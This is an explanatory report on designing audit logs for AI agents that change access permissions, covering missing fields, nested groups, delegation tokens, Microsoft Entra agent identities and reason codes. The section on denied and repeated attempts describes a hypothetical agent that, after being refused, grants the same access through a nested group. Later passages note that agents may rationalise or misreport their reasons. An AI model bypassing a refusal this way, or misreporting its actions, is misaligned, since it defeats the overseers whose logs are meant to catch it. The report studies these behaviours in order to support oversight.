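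GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* gives an example of low fidelity. GitHub hosts software projects, and its log has an event called `account.plan_change`, described as "The account's plan changed." The listed fields include several identifiers for the actor and the request, but not the old or new plan.

Good advice on logging can also lead to low fidelity. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a page of guidance for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends a fixed schema with the time, a trace ID, an agent ID, a session ID, the type of operation, the rationale for the decision and the outcome. A company that logged only these fields would know that access-helper had successfully changed a group membership for ticket HR-2291, but not whose membership or which group. The list is a minimum, so a company can add the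 target and the values before and after the change.

Fidelity is much easier to measure than coverage. An auditor can calculate fidelity from the entries and a list of needed fields. To calculate coverage, she has to know how many actions took place, which she cannot learn from the log alone because some actions may be missing from it.

### What one missing field does

An average understates the effect of a missing field. Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns rules that software can check from recorded fields. Let F be the set of fields required to check a rule, and let S be the set of steps whose records could supply them. For a rule about approvals, S would include the approval as well as the change. If any field in F is missing from the records of every step in S, the rule is undecidable, however many entries the log contains.

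Suppose that anyone who adds a contractor to Payroll-Admins must set an end date no more than seven days away. Suppose also that the payroll record lacks the line with the expiry date, and that no other record contains it. The record would then be the same whether access-helper set the membership to end on 14 October, which complies with the rule, or set no end date, which violates it. Anyone judging by the record would have to call the case undecidable. Ten thousand similar entries wouldn't help, because each would lack the same line.

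The auditor can sometimes find the missing information in records of other steps. If Park's approval had its own record, with an end date that the directory copied automatically, the auditor could use that record. An entry showing that Osei left the group at exactly 17:00 on 14 October would be some evidence of automatic removal, but somebody could have removed him by hand.

Deleting the expiry date affects every rule that depends on it. The table applies four rules, using only the payroll record as evidence.

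| Rule | Complete record | Record without the expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| The payroll system's owner approves the change beforehand | complied | complied |
| Every contractor's membership has an end date | complied | undecidable |
| The end date is at most seven days away | complied | undecidable |
| Nobody belongs to both Payroll-Admins and Payroll-Auditors | undecidable | undecidable |

Nian and colleagues also measure the share of decidable rules, which falls from three quarters to one quarter. Fidelity falls only from 100% to 86%, because six of the seven fields remain. A company checking whether its log is good enough should therefore count the decidable rules before counting the fields.

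Nian and colleagues say that the proposition is not a deep result. Their proof is short because they define a rule as decidable only if the log contains every field it requires, and this definition is slightly too strict. For example, a rule might require both prior approval and an end date within seven days. If the record shows that Park refused, the company broke the rule whatever the end date was, so a log with no end date can still establish a violation, though it cannot establish compliance. The proposition holds without exception only if "required" means that the verdict depends on the field whatever the other fields contain.

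Nian and colleagues point out that if every entry omits a field and the missing information leaves no trace elsewhere, no later analysis can restore it. A company should therefore write down its rules before an agent starts work, list the fields each rule requires, and check that the log has a place for all of them. If it adopts a new rule in December, it may be unable to check October's changes against it.

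### Bulk changes and nested groups

Suppose the company buys new payroll software and access-helper has to add 400 accounts to the group Payroll-Users. The harness may do this with a single API call, which could be recorded in a single log entry. But most rules apply to one account at a time, so if three of the 400 belong to people who have left the company, an auditor needs to find those three.

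Several products omit this detail. Teleport's example entry for removing all members from an access list includes the list's name but not the members' names. To find out who lost access, an auditor would have to reconstruct the membership from all the earlier entries. Anthropic's *Activities*, a reference for the fields of each entry type, shows that when an administrator approves pending requests to enable a connector, the entry includes the decision and the number of requests but doesn't identify the requests.

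Partial failures make a log harder to interpret. Anthropic has an entry type for a failed request to add members to a group, and warns that some of them may have joined before the failure. An auditor can't treat such an entry as a refusal, because some of the accounts may now have access. Redpanda handles partial outcomes better. For a call that affects several resources, it records a separate decision for each one and labels the outcome "Partial" if the system allowed only some of them. Filtering its command-line listing for the outcome "denied" still leaves out calls that the system denied only in part.

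The best solution for the 400 accounts is one record per account, with a shared identifier for the batch, and a single sentence on top:

> The agent access-helper tried to add 400 accounts to Payroll-Users. The directory added 397 and rejected 3. Batch 5520 lists the accounts and outcomes.

The records should list the accounts themselves, even if the agent selected them with a search such as "all staff in the Lyon office", because the same search will return different people next month.

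Many directories allow nested groups, where one group is a member of another, so a single accurate log entry can conceal a large change. If access-helper adds the group Autumn-Contractors to Payroll-Admins, the log will show one new member, but all 38 people in Autumn-Contractors become payroll administrators. When someone adds a 39th contractor in November, that person also becomes a payroll administrator, but the log entry will mention only Autumn-Contractors, so a search for additions to Payroll-Admins will miss it.

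An entry for such a change should say that the new member is a group and how many people it contained:

> The agent access-helper added the group Autumn-Contractors, which had 38 members at the time, to Payroll-Admins. Anyone who joins Autumn-Contractors later will also become a member of Payroll-Admins.

To produce the first sentence, the directory must count the members when it makes the change and store the number. The second sentence can be part of the template, because it is true of every nested group in that directory. For the November addition, the directory would have to check the groups above the one being changed and record that the new contractor had also gained access to payroll. This adds work to every change, and in a large company the chains of nested groups can be long. A reasonable compromise is to do it only for a short list of sensitive groups.

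### Policies that depend on other policies

The effect of a policy edit can be impossible to judge from the edit alone. Suppose one policy lets members of Payroll-Admins change bank details, and another, policy 31, blocks all such changes from outside the company's network. If access-helper deletes policy 31, the entry "deleted policy 31" sounds like routine cleanup, although those administrators can now change bank details from anywhere. If the agent instead adds a policy that allows changes from home, the new policy has no effect because policy 31 overrides it. The addition could go unnoticed for a year and then take effect when someone deletes policy 31.

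The log entry for a policy edit must contain the full text of the policy before and after the edit, and should identify the versions of the other policies in force at the time, so that an auditor can later work out what the edit did. The system could also test a fixed set of requests, such as "a payroll administrator changes bank details from home", before and after each edit and log any result that changed. The test covers only the requests in the set, but a person can read its results. A sentence based on the test should name the tested request and not make a general claim about the policy.

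For one type of change, a request to add a new capability to a custom role, Anthropic logs the administrator's request and reports separately whether the capability is in effect. Redpanda's log lists every policy that took part in a decision, in the order they ran, so a reader can see that an access policy permitted a call and a data policy then stopped it. This explains past decisions, but it doesn't show an auditor what a policy edit made possible until somebody uses it.

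A policy can also make changes that are never logged. When a customer's retention policy deletes a chat or a project, Anthropic's feed doesn't record the deletion. It records only the administrator's change to the policy, which may have happened months earlier. The log entry for that kind of policy change is therefore the last opportunity to record what the policy will do.

### Denied and repeated attempts

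An auditor may judge a successful change differently after learning what came before it. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, changes the content, and sends the new version after a person approves it. If the log records only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or was working around a refusal.

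An agent may work around an access-control refusal by using a different operation. Suppose that at 09:10 the directory refuses to let access-helper add Osei to Payroll-Admins because the approval is missing. At 09:14 access-helper adds him to Autumn-Contractors, a group nested inside Payroll-Admins, which gives him the same access. The second log entry looks harmless on its own, but an auditor who sees both will ask why the agent found another route right after being refused. The two entries need a shared task identifier, because they name different groups and a search for Payroll-Admins would find only the refusal.

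Refusals therefore belong in the log. AWS warns against logging only errors, since nobody can reconstruct a sequence of events without the successes. Logging only successes is just as bad. Redpanda records agents' tool calls even when a policy denied them. But a log's count of refusals may be too low. When automatic attempts to get access to certain connectors fail repeatedly for the same reason, Anthropic may report the failure only once until the reason changes.

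Some repeated entries are harmless. If the network fails after the directory has added Osei but before the harness receives the reply, the harness will probably send the request again, and the log may then contain two additions for one change. A reader can recognize the duplicate from the value recorded before the change, since the second entry would show that Osei was already a member.

A log with no refusals is harder to interpret, because the directory may have accepted the first attempt or nobody may have logged the failed ones. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of how many phases of a run the log covers can't distinguish these cases, and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. For a single change, an attempt number would partly solve the problem, since an entry marked "attempt 3" with no record of the first two shows the auditor that something is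 missing.

### Secrets and redaction

Some values that determine an operation's effect must not appear in a log. If access-helper replaces the password that the payroll system uses to reach the bank, a log of the values before and after would contain both passwords, and anyone who could read it could use the new one. The log can instead record which credential the agent replaced, when it did so, what the credential gives access to and when it expires. Anthropic does much the same for the credentials that its coding agents use with outside services. The entries contain the credentials' names and settings, but never the secrets.

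The identifiers of the old and new credentials both matter. When someone replaces the secret for one of Anthropic's network tunnels, the entry identifies the new token but not the one that stopped working. An investigator who needed to know exactly when a stolen token stopped working would have to work it out from earlier entries.

A redacted field should not look like an empty one. Redpanda prints `[REDACTED]` for values it has removed and warns that an empty field does not mean nothing happened. It also cuts off captured requests and responses after 16 KiB, a limit that a list of 400 accounts in a bulk change might exceed.

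Redacting too much is also a risk. AWS recommends removing personal information before an entry reaches storage, and says this is the only reliable point to do it. The advice is sound for passwords and for private details in an agent's reasoning. But a filter that treats names and email addresses as personal information could remove Osei's identity from the record of his own access, and if Nian and colleagues are right, nobody could recover it later. Using an internal account number is a good compromise, provided the company keeps the list that connects numbers to people for as long as it keeps the log.

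### How current products record an access change

The table compares what the official documentation for six products shows about an access change or a closely related event. A dash means the question is open, so the product may still have the feature. Teleport's cells describe example entries, which may leave out optional fields.

| Product | Operation name | Values before and after | Marker for an AI actor | Slot for a reason | Slot for an approver | Readable message |
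|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fixed list, e.g. `role.assignment.created` | Requested new values; for roles, permissions added and removed | None | None | None | None |
| Anthropic | Fixed list, e.g. `rbac_role_permission_added` | Both for some types, such as changes to administrator keys | None among seven actor types | Some types only | Separate entries for some approvals | One-sentence descriptions in the documentation |
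| AWS CloudTrail | At the level of API calls | — | — | — | — | — |
| Okta | Fixed list, e.g. `access.request.cancel` | Change details for some types | — | — | — | Yes, a display message |
| GitHub | Category and operation, e.g. `repo.create` | None for a change of plan | Yes, `actor_is_agent` | — | — | One-sentence descriptions in the documentation |
| Teleport | Fixed list, e.g. `access_list.member.create`, with codes for success and failure | None | None | None | On access requests, as a separate entry | Short title for each code |

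The operation's name is the only column with an entry for every product. Vendors have standardised the name, which is the easiest part to standardise, but the parameters that determine an operation's effect vary even between event types in the same log. A company that relies on one of these products should look up the exact event types its rules depend on, because the claim that a product "logs access changes" could be true even if the log entry contains only an identifier.

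The readable messages fall well short of a plain-language entry. For example, Teleport's title for a new member is "Access list member added", which doesn't include the name of the member or the list. It is a good heading, and a template could add the missing details from the fields.

Products that record approvals tend to put them in a separate entry from the change, and the auditor can connect the two if both contain the same identifier. In Teleport's examples, the entry for a new access request contains the requested role, and a later entry with the same identifier contains the approval and the name Sam_Waters. Together they show who approved which role. Anthropic's entry for approving several connector requests at once contains only a count, with no identifier for the auditor to follow. The auditor also has to check that the approval covered the same parameters as the change, because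 a change might grant access for two years when only two days were approved.

GitHub is the only vendor in the table with a documented field for an AI actor. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, entries for agents' actions also name the person who initiated them and give the agent session's identifier if there was a session. OpenAI's log identifies the actor by a login session or an API key, and Anthropic's has actor types for users, keys and automated systems but none for agents. If access-helper worked through Dana Ruiz's login, the actor field in either log would be the same as if she had made the change herself.

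## Who acted: the agent and the person it acts for

The payroll record has separate fields for access-helper and for Dana Ruiz. Many logs have a single field called "user" or "actor", and an auditor who finds a name there still has to work out how that person was involved in the change. The person may have asked for it, or may only have installed the agent seven months earlier.

### The roles behind a "user" field

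A name in such a field can have at least five meanings. The table gives an example of each for the Payroll-Admins change, with some invented details.

| Role | Meaning | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | The running copy of the agent that made the change | access-helper, run 8841 |
| Principal | The person or organisation the agent acted for | Dana Ruiz |
| Enabler | The person who switched the agent on | Tom Becker, an administrator, in March 2026 |
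| Owner | The person who maintains the agent | Priya Nair |
| Account | The identity whose credentials the directory checked | agent-access-helper |

If access-helper added the wrong person because of a software fault, the auditor needs to know the instance and the owner. If a thief copied the agent's credentials, the auditor needs to know the account, because the agent may have had nothing to do with the change. She needs to know the principal to judge whether the change was within Ruiz's authority. The enabler rarely matters for a single change, but some products log only the enabler's name. Lena Park, who approved the change, has none of these roles.

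In Microsoft's system for managing agents, owners handle technical administration, while sponsors are accountable for an agent's purpose and for decisions about its lifecycle.

Owners and enablers change rarely, so a log entry can refer to a register of agents instead of naming them, provided the register keeps old versions. The principal can change from one action to the next, so every entry needs a field for it. An agent may alternate between working for a user and working independently, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login. It may also serve a whole team whose members have different permissions, which no widely used protocol supports. If Ruiz and Park both give access-helper instructions in one chat channel, the log entry for a change should name the person whose instruction led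 to it.

### Impersonation, delegation and the act claim

South distinguishes two ways for an agent to act for a user. In impersonation, the agent appears to other systems as the user, for example because it works through her login. In delegation, the agent proves its own identity and also proves that the user has given it some of her authority.

With delegation, both names can reach the log without relying on the agent's honesty. Ruiz logs in and agrees to let access-helper manage group memberships, and access-helper logs in as itself. An authorization server, the system that issues permissions for the company, then gives the agent a token, which is a short signed file that the agent presents with each request. Engineers call the token's fields claims. The important ones might look like this:

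```
{
  "sub": "user:druiz",
  "act": {"sub": "agent:access-helper"},
  "scope": "group.member.add"
}
```

The `sub` claim (for "subject") identifies the user whose authority the agent is using, and the `act` claim (for "actor") identifies the agent. The directory checks the signature, decides whether to allow the change and copies both names into its log. Access-helper can't replace Ruiz's name with someone else's, because the signature would no longer match.

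A log can easily omit one or both names. A directory that logs only `sub` will record the same entry as it would under impersonation. Some older systems accept only a simple API key, so South suggests putting a gateway in front of them that exchanges the token for a key. The gateway can then log both names, but the older system will log only the key. An agent that works by clicking through web pages bypasses these controls, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell its actions from the user's.

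Even an intact `act` claim shows only that Ruiz let access-helper change group memberships, not that she asked it to add Osei. According to South, clicking a button in ordinary software clearly shows what the user intends, but an agent may have to infer what its user wants from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice. Like the "on_behalf_of" field in the payroll record, the token therefore supports only the words "on behalf of Dana Ruiz".

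### Delegation records and authorization transition records

A token may expire within the hour, so an auditor needs a lasting record of who gave which authority to whom. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a format for such records. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the Internet. The draft has no formal standing there, and its field names are placeholders. The first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, appeared in May 2026. The current one is dated 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027. An IETF session request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, includes time to discuss a working group charter, so a finished standard is probably some way off.

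The draft has four types of record. Interaction records cover prompts, replies and approvals, and action records cover what an agent did to another system. The other two types concern authority:

- A delegation record shows who passed authority to whom, what the authority covers and any limits, such as an expiry time.
- An authorization transition record shows a change in permissions during an agent's work. It contains the permissions before and after, the event that triggered the change and the party responsible for it.

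All four records share a task identifier, so an auditor can put them in order and work out which permissions were in force at any moment. For Osei's membership, a delegation record would show that Ruiz had authorised access-helper to edit payroll groups. The addition would go into an action record, because it changed Osei's permissions, not the agent's.

The example records in the draft show why the order matters. At 10:00 an agent creates a calendar event for a user. At 10:01 it gives a second agent permission to send email. At 10:02 the user's approval extends a permission to read the calendar into one to read and write. The examples share a task identifier, and an auditor who treated them as one run would ask how the agent could write to the calendar two minutes before the approval, and where it got the permission to send email, which no other record mentions. Kühlewind and Birkholz wrote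 the examples to show the fields, probably not to describe one consistent run.

The example of an authorization transition record also omits the agent that received the new permission, though it includes the user who approved the change. If there are several agents, the reader can't tell which one received the permission. A company that adopts the format should add a field for the recipient.

The September version barely changes the descriptions of these two record types. It mainly adds a longer account of agents that pass work to other agents, and an option for each agent to keep its own store of records. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this option requires more trust in whoever runs the agent. Another proposal, *AI-Auth* (2026), similarly requires audit trails to record any user or system an agent acts for, but it doesn't include the detailed records.

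### Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent

The meaning of the name in a log can change as a vendor introduces separate identities for agents, as Microsoft's products show. Microsoft Entra ID is a directory of a company's accounts, and its Conditional Access policies determine what a person must do to sign in, such as confirming the login on a phone. The Conditional Access Optimization Agent checks daily for users and applications that no policy protects and suggests new policies or changes to existing ones. Microsoft says it finds an average of 26 gaps per customer per month. The agent can also create policies in report-only mode, in which Entra records what a policy would have done but doesn't enforce it. An administrator must approve any change to an existing policy.

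In June 2025, when the agent was in preview, Microsoft's documentation described it as running as the user who enabled it. By July, Microsoft had added that the audit logs associated the agent's actions with that user. This was impersonation in South's sense, with the enabler's name in the log. In May, according to Microsoft's account that November, the company had already released a first preview of Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities. But according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra Gets New Logging Tools for Agent and Service Monitoring*, the preview initially covered agents from two other product lines, and support for Security Copilot agents, which include this one, was due later.

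Agents with their own identities were still hard to recognise in the audit log. In documentation dated 7 November 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a special record type for agents in the sign-in logs, but in the audit logs Entra recorded agents' activity under older identity types. Creating an agent identity appeared as "Create service principal", the same label Entra uses when an ordinary application gets an identity in a company's directory.

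By January 2026, new installations of the Conditional Access agent ran under an agent identity by default, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*. Older installations could switch to one but not back. In March, Microsoft's guide to the agent's logs still stated that the "Initiated by (actor)" field showed the user who had started the agent. Another Microsoft guide associates the entries with "the user or agent identity who enabled the agent". The most likely explanation is that older installations log a person and newer ones log the agent, but none of these documents makes that clear.

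"Started" is misleading too. An administrator clicks "Start agent" to begin the first run, and the agent then runs every 24 hours. A policy it creates in October may therefore appear under the name of someone who clicked the button in March and has not dealt with the agent since.

Microsoft says Entra Agent ID has since become generally available. At the start of May 2026, Entra Diff's *Service Dependencies* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, recorded a new article on the general release and an edit to the agent logging page. That month, Microsoft's logging page described a new audit log property, `agentType`. Its value is `notAgentic` for people and ordinary applications, `agenticAppInstance` for an agent identity and `agentIDuser` for a user account that belongs to an agent. A second property, `blueprintId`, identifies the template a company used to create the agent.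 The version of the page for Microsoft's cloud in China still described both properties in September.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent on this point. In June 2026, a Microsoft FAQ still stated that audit logs don't distinguish agents by default. It described agent identities as appearing as service principals and agents' user accounts as appearing as users, and advised administrators to look up each identifier separately. The FAQ may be out of date, or it may reflect the fact that software retrieving the log has to send a special header to receive the value `agentIDuser`. A company can check how its own logs record agents by having an agent make a harmless change and then inspecting the entry.

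If the property works as described, Entra's audit log can show that an agent was involved, but not necessarily who it acted for. The log has separate fields for the initiator and the performer of an operation, which could hold the principal and the agent respectively. But the logging page doesn't explain how the fields differ, and it allows an agent to appear in either.

Approvals also make it harder to tell who acted. In January the agent could create report-only policies without approval, but by June Microsoft had turned this off by default, so an administrator now has to approve each one first. The permissions Microsoft lists for the agent's identity let it read settings and create policies, but not change existing policies. If a company connects the agent to ServiceNow, a program for managing change requests, the agent can also carry out a change once someone has approved the request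 there. Microsoft doesn't state in the settings documentation whose account the agent uses to do this.

Entra also adds a tag with the agent's name to every policy the agent creates or modifies. The tag helps when the log shows only a person, but it applies to the whole policy rather than to a particular edit. If Becker later changed a tagged policy by hand, neither the tag nor his name in the log would show whether he or the agent made that edit.

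Better labels help only if monitoring tools recognise them, and Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that companies' existing sign-in alerts and filters don't recognise the new agent types. The choice of identity also affects access control. According to Entra Diff, when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, Conditional Access evaluates the user, so a policy that selects only the agent's identity doesn't cover that traffic. If an administrator blocked access-helper with such a policy, it could still make changes on behalf of Ruiz.

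### Entries for difficult cases

The following entries cover only the change and the identities. The reason and the approval would follow in sentences of their own.

Suppose access-helper runs every night at 02:00 and removes contractors whose contracts have ended. Nobody asked it to remove Ines Duarte on 15 October, and Ruiz, who set up the schedule, was asleep. An empty principal field would be ambiguous, because the harness might have lost the name. Naming Ruiz as the principal would wrongly suggest that the agent was doing a personal task for her. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow a program to take the user's place when no person is involved, but nobody can hold a program responsible. The best choice is to name the company as the principal and to record the schedule separately:

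> 15 October 2026, 02:00 UTC: The agent access-helper removed the contractor Ines Duarte (iduarte) from the group Payroll-Users. It acted on behalf of the company. Schedule 12, which Dana Ruiz (druiz) created on 3 August 2026, started the run.

A person can also trigger a run without knowing it. Microsoft's agent can check every five minutes whether someone has changed an active policy and start a run if so. If Lena Park edits a policy and the agent creates another one ten minutes later, the entry should record her edit as the trigger but should not list her as the principal.

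The next case concerns an administrator who has left. Tom Becker switched on a second agent, policy-checker, under his own account in March 2026 and left the company on 31 August. If the log shows only the enabler, it will attribute a policy from October to a man who no longer works there. Disabling his account would probably stop the agent, since Microsoft's agent fails if the account that enabled it lacks the necessary permissions when a run begins. The company therefore has a bad reason to leave a former administrator's account active. A correct entry makes the problem visible:

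> 12 October 2026, 06:00 UTC: The agent policy-checker created the policy Contractor-Login in report-only mode, using the account of Tom Becker (tbecker). Becker switched the agent on in March 2026 and left the company on 31 August 2026. The agent acted on behalf of the company. The agent's sponsor was Priya Nair (pnair).

The log should name the person who was the agent's sponsor on the day of the change. When a sponsor leaves, Entra automatically passes sponsorship to that person's manager, so an auditor who looked up the sponsor a year later might contact a manager who had never heard of the agent. A company can also lose evidence when it fixes an agent whose account has insufficient permissions. Microsoft's remedy is to remove the agent and enable it again under another account. Removal leaves the policies in place but deletes the agent's history of activity and suggestions, so the company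 should export that history first.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. Suppose Ruiz gives access-helper a task, access-helper passes it to the agent onboarding-planner, and onboarding-planner passes it to group-editor, which makes the change. The `act` claim can describe this chain, because one `act` claim can contain another, with the most recent actor on the outside:

```
{
  "sub": "user:druiz",
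  "act": {
    "sub": "agent:group-editor",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent:onboarding-planner",
      "act": {"sub": "agent:access-helper"}
    }
  }
}
```

The actor is group-editor, and the principal is still Ruiz, since the agents in between only passed on her authority. The entry should include them all the same:

> 12 October 2026, 09:14 UTC: The agent group-editor added the contractor Kofi Osei (kosei) to the group Payroll-Admins until 14 October 2026, 17:00 UTC. It acted on behalf of Dana Ruiz (druiz). Ruiz had delegated the task to access-helper, which passed it to onboarding-planner, which passed it to group-editor.

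The chain shows who took part, but the auditor needs the delegation records to find where something went wrong. If Ruiz authorised only read access and access-helper passed on the same limit, but onboarding-planner told group-editor to make Osei an administrator, the fault lies with onboarding-planner. Whether such records exist depends partly on the type of token. In one design that South describes, an agent must ask the authorization server for a narrower token before delegating, so the server can record each step. In another, an agent can narrow its token without contacting the server. That suits networks of agents from different companies, but the server can't record the delegation, so the auditor has to rely on records from the agents or from the system that receives the final token.

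The last case is a shared service account, an account for programs that several of them use. Suppose access-helper, a backup script and two administrators all use svc-directory, and the directory's log shows only that account. If the harness logged the same request identifier as the directory, the company can match the two records and name the agent. If it didn't, the fact that access-helper was running at 09:14 is not enough, because an administrator could have been logged in at the same time. The correct entry leaves the question open:

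> 12 October 2026, 09:14 UTC: An unidentified user of the shared account svc-directory added the contractor Kofi Osei (kosei) to the group Payroll-Admins until 14 October 2026, 17:00 UTC. Actor: not recorded. Principal: not recorded. The agent access-helper, the script nightly-backup and the administrators Tom Becker (tbecker) and Priya Nair (pnair) had access to the account.

Becker's name is on this list although he left in August, because nobody changed the account's password afterwards. To build the list, the company needs a dated record of everyone who knew the password, and few companies are likely to keep one. Giving access-helper its own account is much easier, though earlier entries still won't show who acted.

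## The reason given for a change

In the payroll record, the only reason given for Kofi Osei's membership in Payroll-Admins is a ticket number, HR-2291. An auditor who opens the ticket can find out what prompted the change, but she may still not know what Osei needed the access for, which rule let a contractor join the group, or why access-helper chose it over a group with fewer permissions. People call any of these the reason for a change, so a single reason field tends to collect a mixture of them.

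### Four kinds of reason

The trigger is the event that started the work, such as a ticket, a message or a scheduled run. The declared purpose is what the person who wanted the change said it was for. The permitting rule is the rule under which the system accepted the change. The model's account is the explanation the agent's language model generated for its choice of operation. The table gives an invented example of each.

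| Kind | Payroll example | Who can write it | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ticket HR-2291 | The ticket system or the harness | Open the ticket and compare it with the change |
| Declared purpose | To correct 14 bank details that the bank rejected | Dana Ruiz | Ask Ruiz, and look at what Osei did with his access |
| Permitting rule | Policy 27, which admits contractors with the owner's prior approval and an end date | The directory | Apply that version of the policy to the recorded fields |
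| Model's account | "Payroll-Readers cannot edit bank details" | The language model | Check the facts it mentions |

Triggers are the easiest to check, because another program stores the ticket. The auditor has to confirm that the ticket is older than the change and concerns the same person and the same access. A valid ticket number is not enough, because if access-helper cited HR-2291 again when adding a second contractor, the number would still lead to a real ticket.

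A change can have a trigger but no declared purpose. Schedule 12 triggered the removal of Ines Duarte at 02:00, but the log can contain a purpose only if Ruiz recorded one when she created the schedule. The purpose should be in the requester's own words. If access-helper shortens Ruiz's message, the log will contain the agent's account of her purpose, and she shouldn't have to answer for mistakes in it.

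The best source for the permitting rule is the system that enforces it. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on many computers. According to its *Audit Annotations*, one annotation in the audit log records whether the system authorised a request ("allow" or "forbid"), and another gives a human-readable reason for the decision. The reason can be empty even when the request is allowed. Even a complete permitting rule explains only why the system allowed a change. Policy 27 would still have let Osei in if Ruiz's motive had been to do a friend a favour.

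*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a log format, the Agent Execution Record, that keeps three of the four kinds of reason apart. Its example is an agent at a cloud company that investigates database failures. The record has a section for the trigger (a support ticket), a section for the authority (the on-call team and the access policy the agent relied on), and a field in every step for the agent's intent. It has no separate field for the purpose. The purpose is fairly obvious in this example because the ticket's summary describes a connection failure, but it would not be obvious from a ticket titled "Access for K. Osei".

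### Google Cloud's reason codes

A company can accept reasons as free text or make the writer choose from a closed list. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* describes the log that customers receive when Google's personnel access their content. Each entry has a reason type, chosen from a closed list of five codes, and a field for details.

| Code | When Google uses it |
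|---|---|
| `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT` | The customer opened a support case |
| `GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE` | Google is investigating or repairing a suspected problem, or giving proactive support |
| `THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST` | Google is responding to a legal request or legal process |
| `GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW` | Google is checking for security problems, fraud, abuse or breaches of compliance |
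| `GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT` | Google is responding to an alert or a known outage |

Recording reasons as codes makes them easy to search and lets software act on them. For example, Access Approval, a feature for approving or refusing access requests, lets customers permit only requests with the customer support code, which wouldn't work if reasons were free text.

The details field determines how much a customer can check. For a support case, it contains the case number, so the customer can look up a case it opened. For `GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE`, Google doesn't share its internal ticket numbers. The customer learns the category and can group related accesses by their shared event identifier, but can't look up the investigation behind them.

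The codes are broad. A review may concern malware, a complaint from another user or money-laundering rules. The list also mixes triggers, such as a support case, with purposes, such as a compliance review, and no code identifies the rule that permits the access. The name `THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST` is misleading because the code also covers legal process from the customer itself. Still, the list works for both people and AI agents. Google Cloud explains that the job title "Support Agent" in an entry means that an AI support agent accessed the content. Such an entry has the same reason field as one for an engineer.

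A closed list also needs a way to handle cases that don't fit. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists twelve codes for requests to use a customer's encryption keys. They include the same five, and three of the others are for requests without a precise reason. One of these, `REASON_NOT_EXPECTED`, means that a service involved doesn't fully support justifications. Another, `REASON_UNSPECIFIED`, means that no justification is available, perhaps because of a bug, and some logs show it as an empty string. If the field is missing, the customer doesn't have the feature turned on. An empty string and a missing field therefore mean different things, and a template that omitted the reason in both cases would hide the difference.

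The third of these codes, `CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING`, applies when a technical problem prevented Google from producing a more precise one. The access could be the customer's own or come from Google's support staff. Google recommends that customers allow requests with this code, because refusing them could cause an outage. The advice is reasonable, but a customer who follows it will sometimes allow a request without knowing which of several reasons applied.

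For access changes, a company could use codes such as "new employee", "contractor", "leaver", "incident" and "other". The ticket's type should determine the code. If access-helper picks it, the code is only a shorter version of the model's account and could be just as wrong. The company should also track how often "other" appears, since an auditor learns little from a list that puts half the changes there.

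### The argument for recording reasons

The argument that a reason field supports accountability has four premises:

1. An auditor sometimes needs to know why someone made a change in order to judge it or to assign responsibility.
2. If nobody records the reason at the time, she may be unable to recover it later.
3. The recorded reason is true, or she can find out that it is false.
4. Somebody compares the reason with the change.

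If all four hold, the log lets the auditor make findings that she could not make from the operation, its parameters and the actor alone.

Some rules can't be checked unless the log gives the reason for a change. If contractors may join Payroll-Admins only for work described in an open ticket, an auditor needs to know which ticket, if any, prompted the change. The reason also affects who is responsible. If Ruiz asked in HR-2291 for Osei to be able to read one report, access-helper went too far by making him an administrator. If she asked for him to have administrator access, the agent did what she asked, and the auditor should talk to her instead.

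Vispute and Kadam defend a version of the second premise for agents. They describe two investigations in which the agent runs the same database check. In one, it is working through a general plan from top to bottom. In the other, it is reacting to three letters in an error message. The tool calls and results are identical, so nobody could work out the intent from them. The model's replies might show it, but Vispute and Kadam point out that the model may not have stated its intent, or may have stated a rationalisation. They conclude that the agent should fill in a structured intent field at each step. This solves the problem of unstated intent, but a model can write a rationalisation in a structured field too. The premise is also weaker for other kinds of reason, such as tickets and old policy versions, because these usually survive in their own systems and the log needs only to identify them.

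The four kinds of reason differ most on the third premise. An auditor can check a trigger or a permitting rule against another system's records, and can partly check a purpose, but she often has nothing to check the model's account against. People's stated reasons pose the same problem. A police officer who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity is unlikely to record that as the reason. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed law enforcement agencies' duty to log why their staff accessed or disclosed personal information in automated systems, according to *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)*, guidance from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator. Lawmakers evidently thought those agencies could do without recorded reasons, even though people supplied them.

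Whether anyone checks the stated reason depends on the company. If an agent cites ticket HR-2291 as its reason for granting administrator access, software can confirm that the ticket existed and was open on 12 October, but a person has to read it to judge whether the work justified that access. If nobody has that job, the log will collect reasons that no one checks.

### How accurate agents' accounts are

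The main objection to the argument is that an agent's account may be incomplete or false. Three studies from autumn 2026 measured how well agents report their own work. They focused more on what agents did than on why, but an agent that misreports its actions is unlikely to report its reasons more accurately.

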